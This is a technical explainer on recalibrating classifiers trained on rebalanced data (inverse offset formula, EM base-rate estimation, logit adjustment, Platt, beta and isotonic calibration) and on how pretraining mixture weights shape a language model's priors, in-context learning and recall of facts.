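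Fine-tuning may repeat a small dataset often enough for a large model to fit it perfectly. If the dataset has 100 different questions with one answer each, extra copies of ten of them might then mainly help the model learn those ten faster. Adding or removing questions could still change how the model answers new ones. But if one question appears 100 times, answered "yes" 90 times and "no" 10 times, no model can fit every record. The loss is lowest when the model gives "yes" a probability of 90%, and further training does not change that.

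## Correcting the probabilities of a model trained on rebalanced data

Developers can often get usable probabilities from a model trained on rebalanced data without retraining it. Some corrections need only the class proportions before and after rebalancing. Others need new cases from the population where people will use the model, and the most flexible corrections need those cases to be labeled.

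### Inverting the offset

If the developer knows what share β of the majority cases survived undersampling, the correction is a formula. Dal Pozzolo, Caelen and colleagues (2015), in *Calibrating Probability with Undersampling for Unbalanced Classification*, study how undersampling biases a model's probabilities, and the inverse of that bias is

p = βp_s / (βp_s − p_s + 1)

where p_s is the balanced model's prediction and p the corrected one. At the clinic, β is 1/99. A patient with a predicted risk of 92% (0.917 before rounding) has a corrected risk of 0.00926/0.0926, or 10%.

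Random oversampling and class weights need the same correction in a more general form. If the share of positives was π in the population and π_s in the training data, then

corrected odds = predicted odds · [π/(1 − π)] · [(1 − π_s)/π_s]

The π here should be the base rate where doctors will use the model. If the clinic lends its balanced model to a hospital where 3% of patients are sick, the risk after a positive test is 20% at the hospital and 7.5% at the clinic.

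Piccininni, Wechsung and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding random resampling techniques for class imbalance correction*, propose a plug-in estimator as the natural correction for models trained on artificially balanced data. They tested it with logistic regression and tree-based models, on simulated patients generated in two ways and on records from the International Stroke Trial. Without the correction, models trained on balanced data had very poor calibration. The plug-in estimator generally improved calibration and left the AUROC the same. Balancing did not generally improve how well the models ranked patients, so the researchers find it hard to justify when the aim is calibrated predictions.

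Any such correction is exact only if it is applied to the true probability in the rebalanced data, and the developer has only the model's estimate of that probability. When the estimate is near 100%, the correction turns small errors into large ones. On the clinic's balanced model, a prediction of 98% corresponds to a true risk of 33%, and one of 99% to a true risk of 50%.

The formula also assumes that the model has learned the full offset, which flexible models often don't do after oversampling. Andersen and colleagues' oversampled model gave some intensive-care patients a 50% risk of death, and about 29% of them died. The formula would have lowered their predicted risk to 4.6%, replacing an overestimate with a more dangerous underestimate.

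### When the base rate is unknown

A hospital that borrows the model may not know how common the disease is among its patients. In 2002, Saerens and colleagues proposed a way to estimate this from patients without a diagnosis, using expectation maximisation (EM), a general method for fitting models when some of the data are missing. Alexandari, Kundaje and Shrikumar (2020), in *Maximum Likelihood with Bias-Corrected Calibration is Hard-To-Beat at Label Shift Adaptation*, set out the steps:

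1. Start with the training proportions as the estimate of the base rate.
2. Correct every patient's predicted risk for the current estimate, using the formula above.
3. Average the corrected risks over all patients, and take this average as the new estimate.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the estimate stops changing.

Suppose the developer applies this to the clinic's balanced model and all 10,000 patients, without looking at who is sick:

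| Round | Estimated base rate | Risk after a positive test | Risk after a negative test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 50% | 89% | 18% |
| 1 | 26% | 74% | 7.2% |
| 2 | 14% | 57% | 3.6% |
| 3 | 9.3% | 45% | 2.2% |
| 10 | 2.7% | 18% | 0.6% |
| Limit | 1% | 7.5% | 0.2% |

The procedure finds the correct base rate because only 1% is consistent with 10.7% of the patients testing positive. Alexandari and colleagues prove that the likelihood it maximises is concave, so the procedure cannot get stuck on a lower peak.

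However, the estimate is noisy when the disease is rare. If chance raised the share of positive tests from 10.7% to 11.4%, the estimated base rate would double from 1% to 2%. The standard error of the estimated base rate is about 0.4 percentage points with 10,000 patients and about 1.4 points with 1,000, which is more than the base rate itself.

EM also needs predictions that are calibrated for the training proportions. Suppose the clinic's balanced model had a flaw that doubled all its odds, so that it gave 94% after a positive test and 31% after a negative one. EM would then estimate a base rate of 13%, when the true rate is 1%. As a partial safeguard, Alexandari and colleagues suggest using the model's average prediction on held-out training data as the starting proportion, instead of the share of positive labels. They prove that this is the only choice for which EM leaves the proportions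 unchanged when nothing has shifted. In the example, it lowers the estimate to about 6.5%, which is still far too high.

The better remedy is to recalibrate the model before running EM, using held-out labelled cases with the same class proportions as the training data. The most common method for neural networks is temperature scaling. A network computes a raw score for each class, called a logit, and converts the logits to probabilities. Temperature scaling divides all logits by the same number, which makes predictions more or less extreme but cannot fix a bias towards one class. Alexandari and colleagues therefore add a constant for each class. In the example, this would remove the doubling, and EM would return 1%. In tests on handwritten digits, small photographs and eye scans, EM with this kind of calibration did better than two methods that retrain the network with class weights.

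The rival methods rest on a simpler idea, which Sipka, Sulc and Matas (2021), in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Prior-Shift Adaptation*, review. If the developer knows that the model flags 80% of the sick and 10% of the healthy, and it flags 10.7% of the new patients, then the base rate q solves

0.107 = 0.8q + 0.1(1 − q)

This needs only the model's decisions, so it can be used even when the model's probabilities are badly calibrated. But if by chance the model flagged 9% of the new patients, the estimated base rate would be −1.4%. Sipka and colleagues report that such negative estimates are common in practice, and they replace the equation with a search for the most likely base rate between 0% and 100%. At the clinic that would be 0%, which would make every patient's corrected risk zero too. Another version of their method adds a prior that favours distributions in which every class has some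 share. In most of their tests on images, their methods did better than EM with Alexandari and colleagues' calibration.

In *Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update*, Zhang, Batista and Kanhere (2026) estimate class shares by counting cases instead of averaging. They first accept the model's most confident predictions and count how many fall in each class. They then go through the remaining cases from the most to the least confident, correcting each prediction for the current class shares, assigning the case to its most probable class and updating the counts. A last pass corrects every case with the final shares and counts again. The probabilities need not be fully calibrated because only the most probable class matters, and the procedure needs no repeated rounds. Zhang and colleagues found that it consistently beat EM on handwritten digits and small photographs.

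It suits those tasks because a good network is nearly certain about most digits, but it would fail at the clinic. The balanced model classifies the 1,070 patients who test positive as sick, which gives an estimated base rate of 10.7%. At that base rate, the risk after a positive test is 49%, so the last pass classifies everyone as healthy and the final estimate is 0%. Zhang and colleagues state that the method assumes an accurate and mostly confident classifier, and a moderately good test for a rare disease doesn't meet either condition.

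All these estimates assume that the features of sick patients and of healthy patients are distributed as they were in the training data, so the problems with SMOTE's interpolated patients affect them too.

### Logit adjustment

A developer who has not yet trained the model can build the correction into training. Menon and colleagues proposed this in 2021 under the name logit adjustment, mainly for image recognition with many rare classes. *Solutions for Fine-grained and Long-tailed Snake Species Recognition in SnakeCLEF 2022* (2022) applies it to photographs of snakes, with 6,472 images of the most common species and 5 of the rarest, and gives its two forms. If f_y is the logit for class y and π_y that class's share of the training data, then the developer can

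- train as usual and subtract τ · log π_y from each logit afterwards, or
- add τ · log π_y to each logit inside the training loss and leave it out when making predictions.

The number τ sets the strength of the adjustment, and 1 removes the class shares exactly.

If the clinic used the second form to train a flexible network on all 10,000 patients, the logits plus the added terms would have to reproduce the real risk of 7.5% after a positive test. Without the added terms, the network would predict 89%, the same as the model trained on the balanced set. Logit adjustment is thus another way to rebalance, and its probabilities are calibrated for a population in which all classes are equally common. This suits its purpose, which *Long-Tailed Partial Label Learning via Dynamic Rebalancing* (2023) explains is to minimise the balanced error, the average of the error rates in each class.

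The clinic can recover its real probabilities by keeping the added terms when it makes predictions. For a population with different class shares, it would instead add the logarithms of those shares to the network's logits. *Long-tailed Visual Recognition via Gaussian Clouded Logit Adjustment* (2023) describes a related method, LADE, which adjusts the logits to the test set's class shares, so the test set can be imbalanced too.

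The effect of the form applied during training, like that of class weights, should fade in a network that fits every training example perfectly. The effect of the form applied after training does not fade, but this form requires a network whose probabilities reflect the class shares in its training data. For networks that don't meet this requirement, *Prior2Posterior* (2024) corrects with the model's own average output instead of the class frequencies, much as Alexandari and colleagues do for EM. Adding this correction to 12 published results on two image datasets raised accuracy in every case, by 0.2 to 1.7 percentage points.

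The assumption that training and test images of a class have the same distribution is also less reliable for rare classes. *Long-Tail Learning with Foundation Model* (2023) points out that a model trained on few images of a class has little basis for recognising new images of it. Adjusting for class shares cannot correct this problem.

### Correcting the intercept

A developer who has labelled patients in their real proportions can measure the error in the model's probabilities directly, without knowing how the training data was rebalanced. These patients must not have been in the training set.

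The simplest correction adds one constant to every predicted log-odds, chosen so that the average prediction equals the observed share of positives. Carriero and colleagues did this for all 30 combinations of learning algorithm and rebalancing method in their simulations. Because they fitted the constants on the test data, the calibration intercepts necessarily became zero in every case. The Brier scores of all models became similar.

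The correction did not change the calibration slopes. If the true log-odds are a′ + b·L, where L is the model's log-odds, then adding a constant to L changes the intercept a′ but not the slope b. At an event rate of 20%, EasyEnsemble had a median slope of 2.31. At that slope, when the predicted odds for one patient are twice those for another, the true odds differ by a factor of about five, both before and after the correction. The corrected model is right on average, but it overstates low risks and understates high ones.

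Even with corrected intercepts, rebalanced models were seldom better calibrated than models trained on the original data with the same algorithm. The exceptions were support vector machines and random forests after undersampling, and random forests after oversampling, in some scenarios with event rates of 20% or 2%.

### Platt scaling

Platt scaling fits a slope as well. It is a logistic regression with the model's output s as its only feature:

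log-odds of the true outcome = a + b·s

John Platt designed it in 1999 for support vector machines, whose raw scores can be any number. Many people who undersample apply it to the model's probabilities, which lie between 0 and 1. Phelps, Lizotte and Woolford (2024), in *Using Platt's scaling for calibration after undersampling*, prove that this cannot work for a model that has learned its undersampled data perfectly. The true log-odds of such a model's cases are

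log β + log[p_s/(1 − p_s)]

which is not a straight line in p_s. The harm is greatest at the top. At the clinic, predictions of 99% and 99.9% correspond to true risks of 50% and 91%, but to Platt scaling the two inputs are almost the same number, so it gives both patients almost the same risk.

An easy fix is to use the model's log-odds as s. For a perfect model, the correct values are then a = log β and b = 1, which the regression can find. If the model's log-odds are too small or too large in magnitude by a constant factor, b corrects that too.

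Phelps and colleagues also prove that Platt scaling on probabilities is right for a different kind of model, one that pushes its predictions towards 50% in a particular S-shaped way. To see how much the choice matters, they simulated populations with known risks and invented four models of the undersampled data, each with a different kind of error. They fitted the corrections on up to a million cases and tested them on another million. These are the typical errors (root mean squared) in percentage points when the average risk was 2.1% and the calibration set had a million cases:

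| Correction | Perfect model | Pushes towards 50% | Pushes towards 0% and 100% | Random errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inverse offset formula | 0 | 1.30 | 5.69 | 0.54 |
| Platt scaling on probabilities | 0.31 | 0.03 | 0.75 | 0.59 |
| Platt scaling on log-odds | 0.03 | 0.12 | 0.31 | 0.51 |
| Smooth curve on probabilities | 0.11 | 0.03 | 0.32 | 0.52 |
| Smooth curve on log-odds | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.51 |
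| Isotonic regression | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.54 |

(The smooth curves come from a generalised additive model, which replaces the straight line of logistic regression with a flexible one.)

No method can do better than the formula for a perfect model, but for the model with extreme predictions, the formula's typical error is more than twice the average risk. When the model's errors are random, all six methods do about equally well, because no function of the prediction alone can remove the noise in it.

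The invented errors are more regular than those of real models, so as a check Phelps and colleagues trained a small neural network to recognise one class in a dataset of forest cover, with 7% positives, and kept a tenth of the negatives. The two corrections on log-odds had the best Brier scores, at 0.0227, and the formula scored 0.0228. Platt scaling on probabilities was the worst, at 0.0245. They tested only one network on one split of the data, so the smaller differences may be due to chance.

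The choice of correction can also mislead a developer comparing several models. After Platt scaling on probabilities, the simulated model with predictions pushed towards 50% looked better than the perfect one.

In the published version, Phelps and colleagues (2025) recommend a smooth curve on the log-odds, unless Platt scaling could have calibrated the same kind of model trained without undersampling. That exception may cover random forests, which often push their predictions towards 50%. The smooth curve needs many positives. With 100,000 calibration cases and an average risk of 0.22% (about 220 positives), its typical error for the perfect model was 0.045 percentage points, compared with 0.018 for Platt scaling on the log-odds.

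### Isotonic regression and beta calibration

Isotonic regression assumes only that a higher prediction never means a lower risk. The standard algorithm sorts the held-out patients by predicted risk and starts with their outcomes, each 0 or 1. Wherever a value is higher than the next one, it replaces both with their average, and it continues until the values never fall, so the corrected risk rises in steps as the predicted risk increases.

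Isotonic regression fits the same steps after any distortion that preserves the order of the patients, so its error is the same for the first three models in the table. But all patients on one step get the same risk, which can lower the AUROC a little. With few positives, the steps are wide and their heights are uncertain. The lowest step often has a risk of exactly zero, which is too confident to report to a patient.

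Kull, Silva Filho and Flach (2017), in *Beta calibration*, offer a compromise with three numbers to fit:

log-odds of the true outcome = a·log p_s − b·log(1 − p_s) + c

If a and b are both 1 and c is log β, this is the inverse offset formula. If a and b are equal, it is Platt scaling on log-odds. If they differ, the correction can stretch predictions near 0 and near 1 by different amounts, which matters after rebalancing because the patients with the highest risks are crowded together near 1. Kull and colleagues found that this correction worked better than logistic calibration for naive Bayes and AdaBoost, whose scores are heavily skewed. They also warn that logistic calibration applied to probabilities can make a perfectly calibrated model worse, because no values of its two parameters leave the predictions unchanged.

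None of these corrections can reverse the order of two patients, though isotonic regression may tie them. In the earlier example of a generator that missed a subtype of the disease, a patient with the subtype and a true risk of 50% gets a prediction of 50%, while another patient with a true risk of 10% gets 92%. Any increasing function of the prediction still ranks the second patient above the first.

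Labelled positives are also the scarcest data when a disease is rare. If the clinic set aside 20 of its 100 sick patients and a fifth of the healthy ones, the intercept fitted to them would have a standard error of about 0.2, so the corrected odds would typically be off by a fifth or more. The offset formula avoids this error because the developer already knows the class proportions.

### Recalibration after SMOTE and after undersampling

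Liu (2026), in *The Hidden Cost of Resampling*, compared several of these corrections on five public datasets. Four had between 24% and 35% positives, and the fifth, on yeast genes, had 34 positives among 2,417 cases, a ratio of 70 to 1. Liu trained random forests and gradient boosting, used five-fold cross-validation with ten random seeds, and rebalanced only the training folds. These are the averages over datasets, models and seeds:

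| Training | ECE | Brier score | AUROC | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original data | 0.052 | 0.111 | 0.850 | 0.530 |
| Class weights | 0.058 | 0.113 | 0.861 | 0.533 |
| SMOTE | 0.061 | 0.114 | 0.867 | 0.546 |
| Random oversampling | 0.064 | 0.114 | 0.863 | 0.545 |
| Random undersampling | 0.186 | 0.177 | 0.839 | 0.555 |
| SMOTE, then Platt scaling | 0.021 | 0.108 | 0.848 | 0.511 |
| SMOTE, then isotonic regression | 0.025 | 0.110 | 0.846 | 0.508 |

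SMOTE worsened calibration only slightly, and Platt scaling then cut the ECE from 0.061 to 0.021. The recalibrated models were better calibrated than those trained on the original data, but Liu did not recalibrate the original models, so the comparison isn't evidence in favour of SMOTE. Gradient boosting had an ECE of 0.082 on the original data and 0.089 after SMOTE, so most of the error that recalibration corrected in those models was there before resampling. Platt scaling might have improved the original models just as much.

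Recalibration also lowers AUROC by more than Liu's summary suggests. Liu reports a loss of 0.002, measured against models trained on the original data. Compared with SMOTE without recalibration, the loss is 0.019, which is more than SMOTE had gained. Part of this loss arises because recalibration sets aside 30% of the training data. Liu attributes the rest to SMOTE and the calibration step, although an increasing calibration curve can't change the ranking of patients within one test fold. However, Liu combines predictions from five folds, each with its own curve, which could change how patients from different folds rank relative to each other.

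Liu also tried the inverse offset formula on the gradient boosting models trained with SMOTE, but it didn't help. The average ECE went from 0.090 to 0.096, which is within chance variation, while isotonic regression lowered it to 0.026. On an income dataset, the formula raised the ECE from 0.035 to 0.082. According to Liu, this happens because SMOTE changes the distribution of features in the minority class, so the error is no longer a plain offset.

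That is true of SMOTE, but it may not be the main reason here. Fully balancing the income data, which has 24% positives, should add about 1.2 to every log-odds. A model whose log-odds shifted by the full 1.2 would overstate risk badly, as the undersampled models did with an ECE of 0.123. The boosted models had an ECE of 0.035, so their log-odds had shifted by only a small part of that amount, and subtracting the full 1.2 would make them understate risk. The formula could fail in the same way after random oversampling, which doesn't change the distribution of features. Testing it there would show which explanation matters more, but Liu applied the formula only after SMOTE.

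### Lost data or a changed base rate

On the yeast data, undersampling raised the ECE from 0.008 to 0.395. Liu argues that the main cause was the loss of data, which left only about 50 training cases. The evidence is a control experiment in which a random forest trained on a balanced random subsample of the same size had almost the same ECE, 0.397.

This control can't separate the effect of the smaller sample from the effect of the changed base rate. Its training set was as small as the undersampled one and also half positive, so the two models should have about the same ECE whichever factor worsens calibration.

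The size of the error suggests that the changed base rate caused it. A model that learned only the proportions of 50 balanced cases would give every gene a 50% probability of being positive. With 1.4% positives, its ECE would be 0.486, so the changed base rate is enough to produce an error as large as 0.395. Losing data probably wouldn't produce such a large error by itself. A random sample of 50 yeast genes in their natural proportions usually contains at most two positives, and a forest trained on it would give nearly every gene a probability close to zero. That forest would be useless for finding positives, but its ECE would be small.

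If the changed base rate caused the error, the inverse offset formula should remove most of it without further labels, but if the small sample caused it, only more data will help. Applying the formula to Liu's undersampled models would test this directly. Liu did not report such a test and recalibrated only the SMOTE models, so the conclusion that a single recalibration step also repairs undersampling goes beyond the experiments. The finding that the damage from undersampling grows steeply with imbalance is also weaker than it looks, because only one of the five datasets had a ratio above about 3 to 1.

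### Choosing a correction

A developer who still has the original data can train on them in their natural proportions, which leaves no offset to correct. For models already trained on rebalanced data, and for logit adjustment, the options compare as follows:

| Method | Information needed | What it repairs | When it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inverse offset formula, plug-in estimator | Class proportions in training and in use | The offset | After SMOTE; when a flexible model has absorbed only part of the offset; when the model has other calibration errors |
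| Expectation maximisation | Unlabelled cases from the new population, and a model calibrated for its training proportions | The offset, when the new base rate is unknown | Poorly calibrated predictions; a rare class and few cases |
| Estimate from the model's decisions | Unlabelled new cases, and the model's error rates | The same | Chance variation can give a base rate of zero or less |
| Incremental prior update | Unlabelled new cases, and an accurate, confident model | The same | When the rare class is seldom the most probable one |
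| Logit adjustment | Class proportions in training | The bias towards common classes | When users read its outputs as real-world risks; the training form also fades in networks that fit their data perfectly |
| Intercept-only correction | Labelled cases in real proportions | The average prediction | When predictions are too extreme or too timid |
| Platt scaling on probabilities | The same | The offset together with an S-shaped pull towards 50% | When the model is well calibrated for its rebalanced data |
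| Platt scaling on log-odds | The same | The offset and the slope | When the error is curved in log-odds |
| Beta calibration | The same | The offset and different distortions near 0 and 1 | When the distortion is irregular |
| Smooth curve on log-odds | The same, with many positives | Any smooth distortion | When positives are few |
| Isotonic regression | The same, with many positives | Any distortion that preserves the ranking | When positives are few |

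## How the training mixture sets a language model's priors

In pretraining, a source's mixture weight should affect a language model much as class proportions affect a logistic regression. One difference is that a prompt isn't labeled with its source, so the model can infer what kind of document it is continuing only from the context, meaning the text so far.

### Mixture weights as priors

Suppose source k has mixture weight w_k and produces the context c with probability p_k(c). By Bayes' rule, the probability that c came from source k, called the source's posterior weight, is

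P(k | c) = w_k · p_k(c) / Σⱼ wⱼ · pⱼ(c)

The best prediction of the next token x is an average of the sources' own predictions, using these posterior weights:

p(x | c) = Σₖ P(k | c) · p_k(x | c)

No other rule has a lower expected loss on the mixture. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives the same result for training tasks instead of text sources. It adds that a trained model approximates the output of Bayes' rule without explicitly working through it, and so inherits the assumptions of its pretraining mixture.

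The posterior odds that a context came from source k are the prior odds, w_k/(1 − w_k), times the likelihood ratio of the context for that source against the others. If a developer raises w_k and shrinks the other weights in proportion, only the prior odds change, so the source's posterior log-odds rise by the same amount for every context. A classifier's log-odds also shift by a constant when its classes are rebalanced.

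Suppose a developer raises the share of chemistry texts from 1% to 10%. The prior odds go from 1/99 to 1/9, which is 11 times higher, so the offset is log 11, or 2.4. If a document opens with the word "Mercury", and chemistry texts open that way 50 times as often as other texts, the posterior weight of chemistry rises from 34% to 85%. Each further clue of the same strength multiplies the likelihood ratio by 50:

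| Likelihood ratio in favour of chemistry | 1 | 50 | 2,500 | 125,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Posterior weight at a 1% share | 1% | 34% | 96% | 99.92% |
| Posterior weight at a 10% share | 10% | 85% | 99.6% | 99.99% |

The offset is 2.4 in every column, but after three clues it hardly matters. Mixture weights have most influence on short or ambiguous prompts.

The offset applies to the probability of each source and affects the answer only indirectly. If chemistry texts follow "Mercury" with a description of the metal 90% of the time, and other texts do so 10% of the time, the model's probability for the metal rises from 37% to 78%. No mixture weight could raise it above 90%, and if all sources described the metal equally often, the weights would make no difference. Which figure is better calibrated depends on how often people who type "Mercury" mean the metal, which can't be determined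 from the proportions of a training corpus.

The extra loss from a low weight is also limited. The mixture gives any document at least w_k times the probability that source k gives it, so the extra loss on a whole document from source k is at most log(1/w_k), however long the document is. That limit is 4.6 nats at a 1% share and 2.3 nats at a 10% share. The survey *The Mystery of In-Context Learning* (2023) cites a bound of the same form, log(N)/τ per token, for a mixture of N components and a context of τ tokens.

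### In-context learning as inference over training tasks

In-context learning is a model's ability to pick up a task from examples in its prompt, without further training. Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021), in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, explain it as the inference just described. In their account, every training document has a hidden concept that governs which words follow which, such as the usual order of facts in a short biography. A prompt that gives the nationalities of Einstein and Gandhi and then names Marie Curie is evidence for that concept, and the model continues accordingly. After n examples, the weight of a wrong concept θ relative to the right one θ* is

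[p(θ)/p(θ*)] · exp(n · r)

where r is the average log-likelihood ratio per example. If the concepts are distinct enough, r is negative in the long run, so the exponential shrinks towards zero while the ratio of priors stays fixed. Xie and colleagues prove that the prediction then converges to the best one. Their proof requires the right concept to have some prior weight, because no amount of evidence can revive a concept with a weight of zero.

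They tested this on an artificial corpus with five concepts in equal shares. In-context accuracy rose with the number and length of the examples in the prompt. In-context learning failed when the prompts came from concepts absent from the training data, as the theory suggests. But the networks only approximated the ideal predictor. In one setting, transformers (the standard architecture for language models) with 12 and 16 layers had the same validation loss but in-context accuracies of 81% and 85%, respectively.

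A model also does not always learn the exact prior in its training mixture. Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, trained small transformers on sets of related tasks, such as predicting draws from urns with different mixes of coloured balls. They compared each transformer with two Bayesian predictors. The memorising predictor's prior contains only the urns used in training, while the generalising predictor's prior covers every possible urn. For example, training might use two urns, one with 80% red balls and one with 20%. If the context then shows 6 red balls in 10 draws, the memorising predictor assigns a 94% probability to the first urn and gives red a 76% chance on the next draw. The generalising predictor gives red a chance of (6 + 1)/(10 + 2), or 58%.

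The transformers behaved like one of these predictors or like a weighted average of the two. Wurgaft and colleagues describe the weight of the memorising predictor with the formula

log-odds of memorising = c · N^(1−a) · (its advantage in loss) − (penalty for its complexity)

where N is the number of training steps and a and c are fitted constants. A third constant sets the size of the penalty. The formula fitted the transformers' predictions closely, with an average R² of 0.97 on regression tasks. With few tasks, the transformers came to memorise the ones they had trained on. With many tasks they used the broader prior for much longer, and larger networks memorised more readily.

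Both studies support the idea that models infer tasks in a roughly Bayesian way. They are weaker evidence about mixture weights, because their main experiments used equally common tasks and so did not measure the offset.

### How models update on evidence

*Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian* (Gupta, Corona and colleagues, 2025) measured the priors of small open models from 2023 and 2024 by asking for the result of a coin flip in 50 different wordings and comparing the probabilities the models gave to "heads" and "tails". Every model favoured heads. A likely reason is that "heads" is more common in text. Some of the models have no single token for "tails", which suggests that the word was rarer in their data.

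Telling a model that the coin was biased had little effect. Models without instruction training gave heads a probability of about 60% to 80% whatever bias the prompt stated. Showing example flips worked better, and three were enough to improve the predictions significantly.

To study how models update, Gupta and colleagues showed them 100 flips, the first half from a coin that lands heads 75% of the time and the rest from one that does so 25% of the time. A standard Bayesian starts with prior counts of heads and tails and adds 1 to the matching count after each flip. Multiplying both counts by a discount γ below 1 before each addition fit the models' predictions better. The best-fitting γ was 0.88 for Llama 3.1 8B, 0.47 for its instruction-tuned version and 0.33 for OLMoE.

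These values mean that older flips soon lose most of their weight, although Gupta and colleagues call the discount slight. The total count can't stay above 1/(1 − γ), so the three models' predictions rested on the equivalent of about 8, 2 and 1.5 flips. Some discounting makes sense when a coin might change, as this one did. But it also makes the prior fade faster than it would under Bayes' rule and keeps the estimate from ever settling. That may be why the models still had not fully matched a biased coin after 100 flips.

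Models update in a less orderly way when the evidence is a passage of text. Kim, Kim and Thorne (2025), in *From Evidence to Belief*, tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o, both now old models, on questions with and without supporting text. True evidence raised the models' stated confidence in every test, but false evidence did not reliably lower it. On school mathematics problems, GPT-3.5 stated an average confidence of 74% with no evidence and solved 8% of the problems. With a false explanation in the prompt, it stated 93% and solved 2%. GPT-4o's stated confidence fell only from 92% to 88% in the same test.

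### Thresholds in what a model learns

The ideal predictor uses every source, however small its weight, but real models have limited capacity and may learn nothing from a source whose weight is too low. *How Does the Pretraining Distribution Shape In-Context Learning?* (2025) separates the error left by training on a finite dataset from the model's ability to identify the right task from its context. Changing the mixture weights can alter what a model learns at all much more abruptly than it shifts the model's priors.

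Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, mixed invented biographies into web text. Each biography gave a person's birth date, birth city, university, subject and employer in varied wording. After training, they counted how many of these facts a model could complete. A 70-million-parameter model trained with 320,000 biographies recalled almost nothing when biographies made up 10% to 25% of the mixture, and its accuracy started to climb steadily only above 30%. A 410-million-parameter model trained with 1.28 million biographies recalled almost nothing at a 30% share but reached 80% accuracy at 40%.

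Longer training barely helped. Gu and colleagues trained the smaller model on a mixture that was 20% biographies until it had seen each biography about 3,000 times, and it still recalled almost none of them.

Their explanation treats the model's capacity as a knapsack. If biographies have a share r of the mixture and each fact has a frequency p within them, then one bit of capacity spent on facts lowers the average loss by r · p. If the loss on web text falls with capacity M as A · M^(−α), one more bit spent on web text lowers the average loss by

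(1 − r) · A · α · M^(−α−1)

Each bit should go where it saves more, so a model should not learn the facts until r · p exceeds this amount. When r is small, a fact's threshold frequency is therefore proportional to 1/M^(α+1). Gu and colleagues estimated α as 0.283 from the loss on web text, which predicts an exponent of 1.283, and they measured 1.152. With these exponents, a model ten times as large can learn facts that are 14 to 19 times rarer. Larger models in the Llama 2, Qwen 2.5 and Gemma 2 families also answered questions about more obscure subjects, as measured by Wikipedia page views.

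Since the threshold depends on how often each fact appears, deleting some facts can help a model recall more. With all 1.28 million biographies, the 410-million-parameter model recalled almost nothing even when biographies made up 30% of the training mixture, a share that already harmed its general abilities too much. When Gu and colleagues deleted half the biographies at random, so that the rest appeared more often, accuracy rose to 37% with acceptable harm to those abilities.

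Below the threshold, the theory predicts that the model guesses from the overall distribution of answers, for instance by giving each birth city a probability equal to the share of people born there. Such guesses can be well calibrated. As the source's weight rises, the model's answers about a fact barely change until the fact crosses its threshold, and then the probability of the right city can jump from its base rate to nearly 1. Facts in real sources differ in frequency and difficulty, so they cross their thresholds at different weights, and the average over a whole source may look smooth.

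### When the training text contradicts itself

If half the training documents answer a question correctly, half answer it wrongly and the question gives no clue about its source, the ideal predictor gives the correct answer a 50% probability. Krestnikov (2026) tested this in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training* by training small transformers from scratch on 5,000 mathematics problems. Each problem appeared once with a correct solution and once with an error. The errors were random in one corpus and coherent in another, meaning that the wrong solutions to each type of problem all used the same false rule, such as a(b + c) = ab + c.

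A common test of such models counts how often the correct solution gets a higher probability than a false one. This test is misleading when errors take many forms. A model that gives 50% to the correct solution and 5% to each of ten errors gets a perfect score, although it only reproduces the frequencies in its training data. Krestnikov therefore adds the probabilities of the correct solution and all the errors that could have occurred, and reports the correct solution's share of that total. The model in this example would score exactly 50%.

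| Parameters | Random errors: comparisons won | Random errors: correct share | Coherent errors: correct share (solutions of equal length) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5 million | 72% | 19% | 47% |
| 12 million | 84% | 32% | 48% |
| 26 million | 89% | 44% | 48% |
| 86 million | 87% | 59% | 49% |

The low shares in the smallest models are partly caused by the measure, because these models spread probability over errors that never occurred. The 86-million-parameter model favours correct solutions over random errors, but by far less than the comparisons suggest. Even the 59% may overstate the effect. Suppose a model put 50% of its probability on the correct solution, 35% on the listed errors, and the other 15% on strings not on the list. Its share would also be 59% (50/85), even though it would not favour the correct solution.

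The correct solution had no advantage over coherent errors at any model size. A similar test replaced names consistently in Wikipedia paragraphs, so that every "France" became "Japan", and the models again did not favour the true version.

The paper's title comes from an explanation that Krestnikov has since withdrawn. Krestnikov first argued that training favours the answers that are easiest to compress, and so favours true answers over random errors, which are hard to compress. The main evidence was that replacing one false rule with two, chosen at random for each problem, raised the share of comparisons won by the correct answer from 47% to 79%. But the correct share was 48% in both cases, and the win rate rose only because the false solutions split their probability between two forms.

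Whether the model can predict the error from the problem does seem to matter. In models with 418 million to 3 billion parameters, the correct share was 54% to 57% when errors were random and about 50% when they followed one rule. It was 43% to 45% when the error depended on a single visible digit, which the models could learn to use. This last result might reflect lower confidence in the correct solution rather than a shift towards the false one, since the correct solution was still more probable than the particular error used in training. The effect also varies among consistent errors. When a rule corrupted only the first multiplication in a problem, the correct share was 56% at 86 million parameters.

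When coherent errors outnumber correct solutions in the training data, a language model usually assigns the false solution a higher probability than the correct one. The smallest model did so in 72% of comparisons when 60% of the solutions in its corpus were false, and in 90% when 80% were false. A model that matched these frequencies exactly would give the false solution a probability of 60% or 80%, and so would favour it in every comparison. Random errors need a larger majority to have the same effect. With four random errors for each correct solution, the 86-million-parameter model gave the correct one a share of 36%, although only 20% of the solutions were correct.

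The difference is larger when a model writes answers by always picking the most probable token. The 86-million-parameter models solved 53% of test problems after training with random errors and 36% after training with coherent ones. Random errors split their probability among many forms, so the correct answer can be the most probable one even if its probability is below half. A model's output can therefore look more truthful than its beliefs, if belief means the probability it gives to a statement.

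A model's beliefs follow the frequency of claims in its training data most closely when the competing claims are each common and regular enough to learn and the prompt doesn't favour one kind of source. Slightly raising a fact's share of the data has no effect if the fact remains too rare to learn. A clear enough prompt can bring out the view of a source that makes up very little of the data. A developer who wants to counter a consistent falsehood needs the correct version to be more common than the falsehood in the contexts where the question comes up, because these experiments give little reason to expect training to favour the correct version otherwise.

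### What mixture optimisation aims for

Methods for choosing mixture weights have other goals. The general formulation of Chen and colleagues seeks the weights that give the trained model the lowest loss on held-out text. Temperature sampling, a simple rule common in multilingual models, sets the weights without a search. It raises each source's original share to the power 1/T and rescales the results to sum to 1, which divides the log-odds between any two sources by T. If two languages make up 99% and 1% of the data, a T of 3.33, which several published models use, raises the rarer language's share to 20%. An infinite T would give the two languages equal shares.

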